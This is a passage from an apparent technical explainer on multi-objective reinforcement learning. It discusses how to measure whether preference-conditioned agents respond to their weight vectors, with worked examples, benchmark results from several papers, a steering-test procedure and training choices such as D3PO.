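A perfectly obedient agent also does not always get the highest cosine. At (0.63, 0.37), Fast has the best weighted score, 7.04 against 7 for Balanced, but its cosine is 0.94 against 0.97 for Balanced, so cosine similarity ranks the wrong policy higher. *PD-MORL* (2022), which uses cosine similarity to guide training, acknowledges that Pareto fronts are not always aligned with preference vectors. It therefore fits a function that converts each preference vector into the direction of its corresponding results, and uses the converted vector during training.

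### Rank correlation

In symbols, the controllability that de las Heras Molins and colleagues define for each objective d is

CO_d = average over w of f_d( w, v(w) ),

where f_d scores the match between weights and returns. Adding CO_d over all objectives gives a total.

For f_d they recommend rank correlation, usually Spearman's coefficient ρ, which shows whether an objective's return rises with its weight. The tester runs the agent under n preference vectors and ranks the n weights on one objective from lowest to highest. The returns on that objective get ranks in the same way, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks:

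ρ = covariance of the ranks / (standard deviation of the weight ranks × standard deviation of the return ranks).

Spearman's coefficient runs from −1, where more weight always brings a lower return, through 0, where there is no tendency, to 1, where more weight always brings a higher return. If only the order matters, the researchers suggest Kendall's coefficient, which is based on how many pairs of results are in the right order. Neither coefficient strictly fits the definition, because f_d takes one preference vector at a time, while a rank depends on the other vectors in the test. A Spearman score therefore depends partly on which vectors the tester chose.

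Across the three test vectors, ρ for speed is 1 for the obedient robot and −1 for the reversed robot. It is undefined for the blind robot, because that robot's returns never vary and so give no ranking to correlate.

| Robot | Hypervolume | Sparsity | Set-based utility | Paired utility | Cosine | ρ for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 61 | 34 | 7.93 | 7.93 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Reversed | 61 | 34 | 7.93 | 4.73 | 0.619 | −1 |
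| Blind | 64 | about 0 | 8 | 8 | 0.905 | undefined |

Even a flawless agent can have a ρ below 1. If the owner moves the slider from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the obedient robot drives Careful four times, Balanced three times and Fast four times. These ties lower ρ to 0.94, although every choice is correct. With three or more objectives, ρ can also fall below 1 because the return on speed can vary with how the remaining weight is split among the other objectives, even when the weight on speed stays the same.

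A more serious weakness is that ranks don't show how much the behaviour changes. A robot whose speed rises from 7.00 to 7.01 to 7.02 as the weight increases has a ρ of 1, just like one whose speed rises from 2 to 7 to 10. The first robot's owner would reasonably call it unresponsive. Detecting this requires measuring slope as well as order.

### Three games

De las Heras Molins and colleagues then tested all these scores on three agents. Only one received the preference vector, so they knew in advance which agent could obey. A score that measures obedience should at least have distinguished that agent from the other two.

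The experiments used three games with three objectives each. In Tetris, the agent earns rewards for dropping pieces quickly, rotating them and clearing several lines at once. In Snake, 256 snakes share a grid, earn rewards for eating food or the remains of other snakes, and receive a penalty for collisions. MOBA is a simplified battle arena in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Its players earn rewards for gaining experience and destroying towers, and receive a penalty for dying.

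All three agents learned with PPO. The conditioned agent received the weights as an input, and training also used them to weight its advantages. The second agent trained the same way, with random weights on its advantages, but its network never received those weights, so it could learn only one compromise between the objectives. The third was an ordinary PPO agent with a single reward.

The researchers trained each agent 30 times on each game with different random seeds. They kept the best runs, judged by success at the game and by return under equal weights. Then they tested the conditioned agent with 30 evenly spaced weight vectors and gave the blind agents the same number of test batches. Each batch averaged 2,048 episodes in Tetris, 128 in MOBA and 4 in Snake.

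| Game | Agent | Hypervolume | Sparsity (thousandths) | Expected utility | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | PPO, blind | 1.33 | 0.4 | 2.31 | 0.79 |
| MOBA | Multi-objective, blind | 0.34 | 0.6 | 1.65 | 0.76 |
| MOBA | Multi-objective, conditioned | 0.37 | 7.2 | 1.69 | 0.85 |
| Snake | PPO, blind | 1.17 | 0.5 | 1.99 | 0.78 |
| Snake | Multi-objective, blind | 0.31 | 0.4 | 1.76 | 0.76 |
| Snake | Multi-objective, conditioned | 1.02 | 8.8 | 1.97 | 0.78 |
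| Tetris | PPO, blind | 0.13 | 0.1 | 5.68 | 0.65 |
| Tetris | Multi-objective, blind | 0.12 | 0.0 | 5.71 | 0.65 |
| Tetris | Multi-objective, conditioned | 0.43 | 23.4 | 5.82 | 0.72 |

The most striking figures are from the MOBA, where blind PPO had a hypervolume of 1.33 and the conditioned agent had 0.37. The researchers rescaled the returns so that each objective ran from 0 to 1 across all agents, and set the reference point 0.1 below the worst result, so the largest possible hypervolume was 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.331. Blind PPO almost reached this maximum, so it must have been close to the best on all three objectives. One of these was avoiding death, even though the researchers added the penalty for dying only to the multi-objective version of the game.

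So the hypervolume was correct. Someone choosing between the two agents should take the blind one under practically any weights, because it played better. But the hypervolume does not show that this agent cannot be steered at all.

In Snake, the conditioned agent had more than three times the hypervolume of the blind agent with matching training, but PPO's was higher still. The conditioned agent had the highest hypervolume of the three only in Tetris. It also had the highest expected utility there, but the gap of 5.82 to 5.71 is no real difference when the spread around each figure is almost 4. Its cosines were slightly higher than the other agents' in MOBA and Tetris and tied with PPO's in Snake.

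In every game, the conditioned agent's sparsity was at least ten times higher than any other agent's. High sparsity is usually read as a bad result. Here it shows that the agent's behaviour varied, but not that the agent obeyed, because the reversed robot's behaviour varies too.

The rank correlations for the conditioned agent are much more informative:

| Game | Objective | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clearing several lines | 0.87 |
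| Tetris | Dropping pieces quickly | 0.73 |
| Tetris | Rotating pieces | 0.70 |
| Snake | Avoiding collisions | 0.96 |
| Snake | Eating food | −0.16 |
| Snake | Eating remains | −0.66 |
| MOBA | Gaining experience | 0.74 |
| MOBA | Avoiding death | 0.52 |
| MOBA | Destroying towers | 0.06 |

In Tetris, a user can steer all three objectives. When the researchers switched the weights halfway through a game, from an equal split between drops and line clearing to rotation alone, the agent began rotating its pieces much more often after a short lag. They attribute the lag to the network's memory of earlier steps.

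The Snake agent obeys only on collisions. Its correlation for food is small enough to be due to chance, and when a user asks it to eat more remains, it tends to eat fewer. The three Snake figures add up to only 0.14, and this difference can't be seen from the total.

### What a low or negative correlation may mean

De las Heras Molins and colleagues suggest that weak or negative correlations could come from the reward design, the training, or the structure of the environment. Their data are not enough to tell which cause applies in which game, but the details of the games give some clues.

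They suspect that the reward design explains the result for remains. A snake earns 0.01 for eating remains, 0.1 for eating food, and −1 for a collision, so under equal weights one collision cancels the reward for eating remains a hundred times. A reward this small could easily leave the agent unresponsive to the weight on remains. But that alone would give a correlation near zero, and the measured correlation is clearly negative, possibly because the weights must sum to one. Increasing the weight on remains takes weight away from the other two objectives, including collision avoidance, and a snake that crashes early has less time to eat anything.

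The opposite problem may affect the towers in MOBA. Destroying one earns 4.53, while a gain of experience earns 0.00169. If towers dominate the total even at a low weight, the agent will pursue them under nearly every vector and the return will stay flat. The researchers did see returns level off in some cases once a weight passed a certain value. This is the unit problem again, and rescaling the rewards before training might fix it.

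Differences in training may also explain why the correlations varied between games. The researchers searched for good training settings for the conditioned agent only in Tetris, and used the software's default settings in Snake and MOBA. Tetris is also the only game in which all three correlations were high. With only one tuned game out of three, this could be a coincidence, but it would be rash to conclude from the Snake and MOBA results that such agents cannot learn to obey in those games.

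The environment can also make obedience impossible. Suppose the delivery robot had a third objective, undamaged parcels, and every way of driving that protected pedestrians protected parcels equally well. Shifting weight from safety to parcels would then change nothing, however well the agent was trained. To check for this, a designer can train a separate agent on parcels alone. If it delivers more undamaged parcels than the conditioned agent ever does, the conditioned agent failed to learn better behaviour that was available.

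### GraphAllocBench

*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger set of tests. In its 19 problems, an agent distributes a city's resources, such as water and labour, among competing demands that each need a particular combination of resources. The designer can choose the objectives freely, and so can create fronts with dents, gaps or sudden jumps.

Alongside hypervolume, the benchmark reports the proportion of non-dominated solutions. The tester runs the agent under evenly spread preferences and calculates the share of results that none of the agent's other results dominate. If the delivery robot responded to four vectors with Fast, Balanced, Careful and a dominated result of (6, 6), the proportion would be 0.75. Hypervolume ignores such failures as long as the result for some other vector covers the same area. The proportion therefore gives some indication of whether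 a single request is likely to turn out well, but it does not measure obedience, since the reversed robot scores a perfect 1.

Obedience is the business of the ordering score. The program raises the weight on one objective from 0 to 1 in steps, fills in the other weights at random, and records the returns on that objective. It then calculates Spearman's coefficient between the returns in the order they occurred and the same returns sorted from lowest to highest. Sorting the returns themselves avoids the penalty for ties, so the delivery robot with its long flat stretches would score a full 1 instead of 0.94. Finally, the program rescales the coefficient,

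score = (ρ + 1) / 2,

and averages over all objectives and repetitions.

The rescaling makes weak results look better than they are. Returns in random order give 0.5 on average, and a score of 0.54 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.08. Doubling the score and subtracting one gives the correlation.

More importantly, the algorithm assigns a score of 1 if all returns in a sweep are equal. This avoids penalizing an agent that has a good reason not to change, but it also gives a perfect score to one that ignores its input. The agent in this benchmark acts without randomness, so if it ignored its input completely, it could produce identical returns throughout and get a perfect ordering score. None of these identical results would dominate another, so its proportion of non-dominated solutions could also be perfect. Only hypervolume would then give any sign of a problem. De las Heras Molins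 and colleagues leave the correlation undefined in this case, which is safer.

Jiang and colleagues compared three network designs on their three largest problems, which have 100 demands, 100 resources and five objectives. These problems have simple objective functions and are difficult because of their scale. The plain network takes in the whole allocation as a single list of numbers. The two graph networks represent each demand and resource as a point, pass information between connected points, and then pool it into a summary. One pools by combining averages and maxima. The other uses attention, which lets the preference vector influence how much each point counts. Each design was trained five times, for a million steps each time.

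| Network | 6a: hypervolume (millions) | 6a: ordering | 6b: hypervolume | 6b: ordering | 6c: hypervolume | 6c: ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.3 | 0.88 | 3.1 | 0.85 | 5.5 | 0.84 |
| Graph, simple pooling | 6.7 | 0.75 | 6.8 | 0.73 | 18.4 | 0.59 |
| Graph, attention | 12.9 | 0.68 | 12.7 | 0.67 | 30.2 | 0.65 |

On problems 6a and 6b, the rankings by hypervolume and by ordering score are exactly opposite. The graph network with attention had about four times the hypervolume of the plain network but the lowest ordering score, even though its designers had built the preference vector into the pooling to make it more responsive. Converted back to correlations, the ordering scores for 6a are 0.36 and 0.76. On 6c, simple pooling did worst on ordering, with a correlation of 0.18.

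The hypervolume gap is less dramatic than it looks, because with five objectives the volume is a product of five lengths, so raising every return by 31 per cent multiplies it by 3.9. Still, a user could well value 31 per cent higher returns on every objective more than better steering. The plain network's results were also poor by its own standard, since only 6 per cent of them were non-dominated on all three problems. Jiang and colleagues think it may settle on stable, well-ordered solutions that are far from the best possible ones. Their three scores don't show which network would serve a user better, but paired expected utility could.

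On the 16 smaller problems, Jiang and colleagues compared their PPO agent with three earlier methods, including *PD-MORL* and the method from *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The latter paper had reported better hypervolume and sparsity than all its competitors, and in this comparison its method had the highest hypervolume on 10 of the 16 problems. On problem 5c, it had higher hypervolume than the PPO agent, 0.92 to 0.90, but a much lower ordering score, 0.65 to 0.92, or a correlation of about 0.29 to 0.83. On problem 4a, it was best on both measures. High hypervolume often accompanies obedience but does not guarantee it.

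Jiang and colleagues caution that five runs per method, with large variation on the hardest problems, show trends but do not establish firm rankings. For the three games, the researchers selected runs for good play rather than obedience, so the correlations do not show how much controllability varies between training runs. They also made their blind agents blind on purpose, so the experiment proves that the standard scores can fail to detect a total lack of control, but it does not show how many published agents with good scores have that fault.

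### What the usual scores are still good for

An agent can't obey a request for behaviour it never learned, and hypervolume is a reasonable check on what it has learned. If every result in one set is worse than some result in another, the better set always has the larger hypervolume, which many other measures don't guarantee. If an agent's hypervolume is low, steering tests would be premature. Comparing two agents' hypervolumes is fair only if both agents have the same reference point and scaling of returns.

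Once a designer knows that the agent responds in the right direction, sparsity indicates how finely a user can adjust its behaviour. Set-based expected utility suits stored libraries and menus, where a program or person picks the best item. For a single conditioned network, the paired version should replace it and be reported with a rank correlation for each objective. In MOBA, a user would have learned from those correlations to expect some response on deaths and experience and almost none on towers, and from the hypervolume that plain PPO played better.

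## How to run a steering test and read it

A steering test changes the preference vector in steps, keeps everything else the same, and records each return. Huang and colleagues used rank correlation to measure the order of the results. They also measured how strongly their walking humanoids responded and how much the response worsened performance on the other objectives. Their test is worth copying, although its scores need careful reading.

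### Setting up

The tester first lists the objectives the user can adjust and fixes a scale for each. Huang and colleagues convert every reward to a number between 0 and 1 with bounds set in advance, such as 0 to 40 centimetres for step width and −800 to 0 watts for energy. The bounds must stay the same for every agent and every vector. Halving the range for step width would double every slope measured on it but would not change the order of the results.

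The tester also needs a rule for scoring falls. A humanoid lying on the floor uses little power, so a raw energy score would reward it for falling. Huang and colleagues give every step after a fall a score of 0 on all objectives and divide the total by the full 300 steps. Under this rule, a vector that makes the robot fall lowers every return, which can look like leakage, so the tester should report the fall rate and the return on the basic task separately.

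The test also needs an agent that is known to ignore the vector, such as the blind agents that de las Heras Molins and colleagues trained. Any response this agent seems to show is noise, and a real response has to be clearly larger. A substitute that takes less compute is to shuffle which vector goes with which result several hundred times and see what scores chance alone produces.

Huang and colleagues instead calculated a baseline. A policy that scored 0.5 on all five objectives under every vector would have a hypervolume of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Their policies reached at least three times that. But a blind policy that scored 0.8 on every objective would reach 0.33, slightly more than the best of theirs under the same scoring rule. A calculated baseline can't replace a real blind agent, which may be very good at the task.

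### The axis sweep

For each objective in turn, the tester raises its weight while the other weights keep their proportions. If α is the weight on objective k, the vector is

w(α) = α × e + (1 − α) × u,

where e puts all the weight on objective k, and u is a fixed mixture of the others whose weights sum to one. Huang and colleagues use 15 evenly spaced values of α from 0.05 to 0.95 and divide the remaining weight equally. If the delivery robot's objectives were speed, safety and undamaged parcels, the sweep for speed would start at (0.05, 0.475, 0.475), pass through (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and end at (0.95, 0.025, 0.025).

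The agent should face the same conditions under every preference vector. *PROMO* (Mousa, Rachman and colleagues, 2026) tested a four-legged robot with the same scripted commands and disturbances under each vector, so that the effect of an unlucky push would not be mistaken for an effect of the weights.

The ordering score of Jiang and colleagues uses random values for the other weights instead. On two of their harder problems, the average score stayed fairly stable when they changed how they drew those weights. Fixed proportions are still safer, because only they guarantee that a perfect agent's return will rise or stay level as the tested weight rises. But one sweep covers only a single line through the space of preferences, so it is worth repeating with a lopsided mixture, such as three parts safety to one part parcels.

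### Slopes, leakage and order

Huang and colleagues collect the results in a preference-reward responsiveness matrix. The entry for return j and weight k is the average slope of that return during the sweep for k:

R(j, k) = average over steps of ( change in return j / change in weight k ).

They derive four measures from the sweeps:

- Self-response is R(k, k), the slope of an objective's return against its own weight.
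- Cross-response measures leakage. It is the average size of R(j, k) over all the other objectives, ignoring plus and minus signs.
- Selectivity is the average self-response of all objectives divided by their average cross-response.
- Rank accuracy is the share of pairs of points in a sweep where the higher weight has the strictly higher return. Fifteen points make 105 pairs.

This example reuses the obedient, reversed and blind delivery robots and adds the robot whose speed rises only from 7.00 to 7.02, called the faint robot here. In the same speed sweep, its safety falls from 7.00 to 6.98. In its safety sweep, the two objectives swap these values. With bounds of 2 and 10 for both objectives and no noise in the results, the four robots score as follows.

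| Robot | Self-response | Cross-response | Selectivity | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Reversed | −1.11 | 1.11 | −1 | 0 |
| Blind | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Faint | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1 | 1 |

Only self-response shows that the faint robot is worse than the obedient one. On the other measures, the faint robot scores at least as well. The obedient robot makes no mistakes, yet its rank accuracy is only 0.69 and its selectivity is no better than the faint robot's. A tester therefore has to know what a perfect agent would score to interpret these measures.

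### What a perfect agent would score

The derivations below apply the definitions to an agent that always follows the policy with the highest weighted score. They do not come from the literature.

De las Heras Molins and colleagues call it a natural, though often unstated, assumption that each return rises with its own weight. For an axis sweep, this can be proved. Suppose v is the best return vector at weights w, and v′ is the best at w′. Then

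w · v ≥ w · v′ and w′ · v′ ≥ w′ · v.

Adding the two conditions and rearranging gives

(w − w′) · (v − v′) ≥ 0.

In an axis sweep, the weighted score is αa + (1 − α)b, where a is the return on the objective under test and b is the return on the fixed mixture of the others. Raising α cannot lower a. By the inequality, the change in a must be greater than or equal to the change in b, so if a fell, b would fall at least as much. The new policy would then be worse on both, and the agent would have done better to keep the old one.

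A fall larger than the noise means that, at one of the two weights, the agent would have scored higher by behaving as it did at the other.

The rule does not always hold between arbitrary weight vectors when there are three or more objectives. Suppose only two policies exist, with returns of (0.6, 0.9, 0) and (0.7, 0, 0.9). At weights (0.3, 0.7, 0), the first policy wins by 0.81 to 0.21. At (0.2, 0, 0.8), the second wins by 0.86 to 0.12. Moving from the first weight vector to the second lowers the first weight from 0.3 to 0.2, yet the first return rises from 0.6 to 0.7. The first return rose because changes in the other two weights made the agent switch policies.

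Correlations over scattered vectors can therefore give an optimal agent a low score. With these two policies and vectors drawn evenly from the whole space, Spearman's coefficient for the first objective would be only about 0.11, even though the agent chose correctly every time.

Mousa and colleagues tested their robot in simulation with 100 scattered weight vectors over three objectives: tracking commands, stability and efficiency. The average correlation was 0.843, and they attribute the spread around the trend to the other two weights. The correlation may therefore understate how closely the policy follows the weights, but without axis sweeps it is hard to say by how much.

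The same policy averaged a correlation of only 0.662 on four vectors, one balanced and three that each favoured one objective. With so few vectors, one pair of results in the wrong order can lower the correlation from 0.95 to 0.63. Correlations are comparable only if they come from the same set of vectors.

Even an axis sweep loses its guarantee if training includes a reward outside the vector. Huang and colleagues give the walking task a fixed weight of 0.3, while the style weights sum to 1. Imagine two ways of walking, with these scores:

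| Way of walking | Arm swing | Mixture of other styles | Task | Total at arm-swing weight 0.2 | Total at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylish | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | **0.82** | 0.58 |
| Task-focused | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.54 | **0.66** |

A perfect agent switches from the stylish walk to the task-focused one as the weight on arm swing rises, so its arm swing falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The extra weight on arm swing came from the other styles, where the stylish walk had its main advantage, so the task-focused walk's higher task return was enough to give it the better total. If a return falls as its own weight rises, the tester should check whether the return on a fixed reward rose at the same point.

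The reward may also differ from what the user notices. On the real robot, Mousa and colleagues compared equal weights with (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), a vector from the same axis sweep that favours tracking. The robot's position error fell by 24 to 39 per cent in the three sets of trials, but its velocity error rose in all three, from 0.44 to 0.75 metres per second in the fastest set. The tracking reward is based on velocity, but it may still have risen because its formula limits how much one large error can lower it. A user watching the speed would think the robot was not following the preference for tracking, so the tester should record physical outcomes as well as rewards.

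### Ties, end points and necessary leakage

The obedient robot's rank accuracy is low because of its dead zones. In a 15-point sweep from 0.05 to 0.95, it drives Careful six times, Balanced three times and Fast six times. Two results from the same group are equal, and rank accuracy counts equal results as failures. There are 15 + 3 + 15 = 33 such pairs, so only 72 of the 105 pairs are ranked correctly, which gives a rank accuracy of 0.69. Spearman's coefficient penalizes ties less and is about 0.93.

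Noise can raise rank accuracy by breaking ties. If every result varies slightly at random, about half of the 33 tied pairs will come out in the right order, which raises the robot's rank accuracy to about 0.84 and the blind robot's from 0 to about 0.5. A rank accuracy near 0.5 therefore usually means no control, while 0.69 may be perfect if the results are exactly repeatable.

A tester who doesn't know the best policies can estimate the ceiling from the agent's own results. For each vector in the sweep, the tester picks the result that scores highest under that vector's weights, out of all the agent's results, then calculates rank accuracy for these picks. If the agent scores 0.70 and the picks score 0.72, steering accounts for very little of the shortfall from 1.

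The slopes have a different weakness. With evenly spaced points, every step has the same change in weight, so the returns in between cancel out of the average:

slope = ( last return − first return ) / ( last weight − first weight ).

The obedient robot's self-response is (1 − 0) / 0.9 = 1.11. The calculation uses only the first and last results, so a robot that drove Careful at the first point, Fast at the last and anything in between would have the same self-response. For the same reason, adding more points does not reduce the noise. The tester should plot the whole curve. A straight line fitted through all 15 points gives a steadier estimate of the slope.

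Some leakage comes from the trade-off between objectives. The obedient robot can gain speed only by giving up safety, so its cross-response equals its self-response and its selectivity is 1. More generally, a perfect agent that gains on the objective under test must lose something on the mixture of the others, because otherwise the new policy would already have been better at the old weights. When there is no fixed reward, an agent that responds clearly without any leakage must have been performing below its best at the lower weight.

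Cross-response ignores signs, so it also counts improvements as leakage. In the fast trials on the real robot, the vector that favoured efficiency reduced the body's peak tilt from 0.27 to 0.17 radians compared with equal weights. Few users would object to a steadier robot, so the tester should check the signed entries of the matrix before calling low selectivity a defect.

To find out whether a loss was avoidable, the tester can score all of the agent's results with the weights used at that point. If another result scores higher, the agent gave up more than it had to. If none does, the tester can check further by training a separate agent for those weights alone, as in the parcel example.

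### Repeating the test and reporting it

Huang and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds and tested every trained policy three times, using the same evaluation seeds throughout. They averaged each policy's three tests, then calculated the spread across the three policies. Averaging repeated tests reduces the effect of luck during evaluation, and the spread across policies helps show whether training again would produce a similar agent. Treating a method's nine test results as independent would understate the uncertainty.

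Three training seeds are enough to detect only large differences. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, used at least 16 for their main comparisons and shared the seeds between conditions to allow paired comparisons. In one part of the study, even 16 seeds could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation. To conclude that there was no effect, they required a separate test showing that any difference was smaller than half a standard deviation, not just a non-significant result.

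Averages over seeds describe the training method. Anyone deploying a single trained policy should test that policy, because it may be worse than the average.

The report should give a separate curve, slope and rank accuracy for each objective. One training method for the humanoids had an average rank accuracy of 0.81, but only 0.53 for smoothness, which is little better than chance.

### Corners and rare vectors

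A sweep that ends at 0.95 never reaches the corners, where one objective has all the weight. There, even a perfect agent gains nothing by protecting the other objectives. If speed has a weight of 1, Fast at (10, 2) and a policy at (10, 0) score the same. The agent can follow the weight vector exactly and still behave terribly, so the main figure to report at the corners is the failure rate.

In the simulation by Mousa and colleagues, the robot fell in 7.5 per cent of runs on average, and the falls were concentrated near the extreme vectors. Training used a truncated range of vectors, so some of these falls may have occurred because the policy was trained little or not at all near the extremes.

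Which vectors are rare depends on how the training program draws them. With five objectives and all vectors equally likely, the weight on a given objective exceeds 0.8 in only 0.16 per cent of episodes. The lopsided distribution that Huang and colleagues use raises this to 1.6 per cent, but makes nearly equal weights rarer. Lu and colleagues' CAPQL algorithm draws only from a cone around equal weights. A tester should plot the training vectors, then choose test vectors from the regions where there are few. Drawing test vectors from the training distribution, as Huang and colleagues do for their 50 random ones, puts few test vectors in those regions too.

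A vector can also be new to the agent and still be an easy test. *One Model for All* (2026) tests language models on vectors that were absent from training, but the training set included the corners. The paper notes that this measures only interpolation between known vectors. *MODULI* (2024) creates larger gaps by removing recorded runs from whole regions of preference, and measures how far the returns there deviate from a prediction. To test extrapolation, a designer would have to exclude the region around a corner from training and then test the agent there.

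Bonin and colleagues summarise such failures with a useful measure called abandoned preference mass, the share of preference vectors for which an agent gets less than 90 per cent of a reference agent's utility. They used it to study hindsight relabelling, a training technique that replaces the requested vector in stored experience with the trade-off the agent actually achieved. Relabelling harmed 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and abandoned preference mass averaged 69 per cent in those cases. Bonin and colleagues calculate the measure from each agent's saved Pareto front, but for a steering test it is better to use the result the agent produced for each vector, because that is what the user would get.

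The usual relabelling formula wrongly sets negative values to zero, so an objective with only negative rewards, such as energy use, can never receive any weight in the relabelled data. If an agent ignores only objectives of this kind, the tester should check the code for a similar mistake.

### Changing the vector during a run

Users may want to change the preference vector while the agent is working, but training usually keeps it fixed for a whole episode. The agent may therefore have had little training in following a new vector from states reached under the old one.

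De las Heras Molins and colleagues ran a test of this kind in Tetris. At step 500 of a 1,000-step game, which lasted about a minute, they changed the weights from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0, 0, 1). The agent adapted after a short lag, which they attributed to the network's memory. This was a single game, so it does not show how reliably the agent adapts.

*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) describes a similar test on a simulated humanoid, which had to balance following speed commands against yielding to pushes. The preference weight changed every four seconds in a 12-second run, and the humanoid adapted smoothly without becoming unstable.

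Frequent changes to the preference vector may be riskier. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second network sets the vector for a robot that carries loose, stacked loads. To avoid unstable switching, it updates the vector less often than the robot selects its movements, and training penalises abrupt changes. The test should therefore change the vector at least as fast and as sharply as users will.

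The lag is the time from the switch until the rewards come within the normal variation of comparison runs that use the new vector from the start. The tester should switch in both directions and at several moments. The tester should also record the worst behaviour during the transition as well as the final level, because a robot that adapts in one second but falls in one run out of ten has failed the test.

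A switched run may never catch up, even if the agent follows the new preferences perfectly. In Tetris, for example, a badly built stack stays on the board and limits what any player can do next. To separate this from a fault in the network, the tester can save the game state at the moment of the switch and restart from it with the network's memory cleared. If the lag disappears, the memory caused it; otherwise, the likely cause is the state of the game or too little training on that combination of state and preference vector.

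### From symptom to next check

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| No return changes under any vector | Preference collapse, or the vector does not reach the network | Compare action probabilities in the same state at opposite corners |
| One return stays flat | Its reward is too small, or no better behaviour exists | Train a separate agent on that objective alone |
| Flat stretches with sudden jumps | Dead zones between the best policies | Add sweep points near the jump and compare weighted scores |
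| A return falls during its own sweep | Noise, poor learning or a reward outside the vector | Repeat the test, then plot the fixed reward |
| Low correlation over scattered vectors, but rising sweeps | Influence of the other weights | Repeat the sweeps with a different mixture |
| High rank accuracy, but tiny self-response | The agent barely responds, or the bounds are too wide | Compare the size of the change with the blind agent's |
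| High cross-response | A real trade-off, or an avoidable loss | Look for a better result among those the agent produced |
| Failures at only some vectors | Extreme weights, or too little practice there | Plot failures beside the training vectors |
| Slow or unstable change during a run | Network memory, or a state left by the old vector | Restart from the saved state with the memory cleared |

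## Training choices that make an agent follow or ignore the vector

An agent that behaves almost the same under every preference vector has undergone preference collapse. A steering test can detect collapse but not its cause, which may be which vectors the training program samples, where it combines the objectives, or how the vector enters the network. Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other on the second possible cause.

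### How a policy comes to ignore its input

In the doorway example, cutting the corner had a weighted advantage of +0.4 under (0.8, 0.2) and −1.4 under (0.2, 0.8). If the network does not yet distinguish the two vectors, it effectively learns from their average, −0.5, and cuts the corner less often under both. The owner who wants speed gets a more cautious robot because the advantage under the other vector is larger in magnitude.

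Distinguishing between vectors also increases the training reward only modestly. If all slider positions are equally likely, a perfect robot has an average weighted score of 8.13. A robot that always drives Balanced scores 7 at every position, which is 86 per cent of the maximum average. To do better, the network has to change its behaviour for some vectors without making it worse for the others.

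The vector is also often a tiny part of the input. In Humanoid, a simulated robot that Ambadkar and colleagues used, the state has 348 numbers and the preference vector has two.

Yang, Sun and Narasimhan noted in 2019 that it is hard for one model to be optimal under all preferences, because returns can change a great deal with them. *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2020) reports that a single continuous family of policies could not represent the best trade-offs well. The good policies fell into separate families, each covering one segment of the Pareto front, so the method keeps many networks. More recently, *One Model, Many Goals*, which concerns language-model agents, reports that sensitivity to the preference vector is lost when training samples one preference per update, and attributes this to interference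 between gradients.

### Sampling vectors

Drawing preference vectors evenly can still produce uneven training data. *PD-MORL* explains that a robot told to save energy moves slowly and rarely falls, so its episodes last longer than those of a robot told to hurry. If slow episodes last 300 steps and fast ones 100, three-quarters of the training data comes from vectors that favour saving energy.

*PD-MORL* has two remedies. The first is to store several copies of each step of experience, each with a different randomly drawn vector. This is valid because the separate rewards for speed and energy do not depend on the weights, so the agent can use the same step to learn about any vector. (The relabelling that Bonin and colleagues found harmful uses the trade-off the agent achieved, not a random vector.) The second is to divide the space of vectors into regions and assign a separate process to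 collect experience in each.

PPO can use only the second remedy, because it needs fresh experience collected by the current policy under the vector it is training on. The number of parallel environments therefore matters. Ambadkar and colleagues used four and drew a new vector only when an episode ended, so each update covered a handful of vectors. Huang and colleagues used 4,096 environments. An update that covers only a few vectors may improve behaviour under those and worsen it under others, and nothing corrects the damage until the program draws similar vectors again.

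### Whether conflicting objectives are to blame

Ambadkar and colleagues trace poor preference-conditioned policies to two faults, collapse and cancellation between objectives. An objective's gradient is the direction of change in the network's parameters that improves that objective fastest, and two gradients conflict if the cosine between them is negative. On their simulated robots, gradients conflicted in 36 to 53 per cent of training steps.

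They also measured how much of the advantages cancels out when the program adds them. In the doorway at (0.8, 0.2), speed contributes +0.8 and safety −0.4. The magnitudes total 1.2 but the sum is 0.4, so two-thirds cancels out. In their experiments, cancellation reached about 60 to 65 per cent.

Both figures show that the objectives disagree, but disagreement is not necessarily a defect. For an owner with those weights, cutting the corner really is worth only 0.4. And a well-trained agent must have conflicting gradients. At the best policy for weights w₁ and w₂, no small change in the parameters can improve the weighted score, so the gradients g₁ and g₂ satisfy

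w₁ g₁ + w₂ g₂ = 0,

which means that they point in exactly opposite directions. Ambadkar and colleagues saw signs of this themselves. Objectives often agreed early in training, while the robots were learning basic skills, and conflict rose sharply as the policies approached the Pareto front.

### D3PO step by step

D3PO modifies PPO in three places. The critic has a shared body and one output per objective, which gives a separate advantage for each objective. D3PO normalises these advantages so that an objective measured on a larger scale does not dominate.

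D3PO then applies PPO's clipping to each objective separately and brings in the weights only afterwards. It maximises

sum over i of wᵢ × average of min( r × Aᵢ, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ ),

where r is again the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and Aᵢ is the advantage for objective i. The more common order adds up the weighted advantages first and clips once.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that the two orders can give different gradients only when r is outside its bounds and the objectives' advantages have different signs. Suppose the robot used to cut the corner with probability 0.30 and PPO's upper bound is 0.36, but updates made for other situations have raised the probability to 0.40. With weights (0.8, 0.2), weighting first gives an advantage of +0.4, which clipping cancels, so the probability doesn't change. Clipping first cancels only the +0.8 from speed, so the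 −0.4 from safety remains and lowers the probability.

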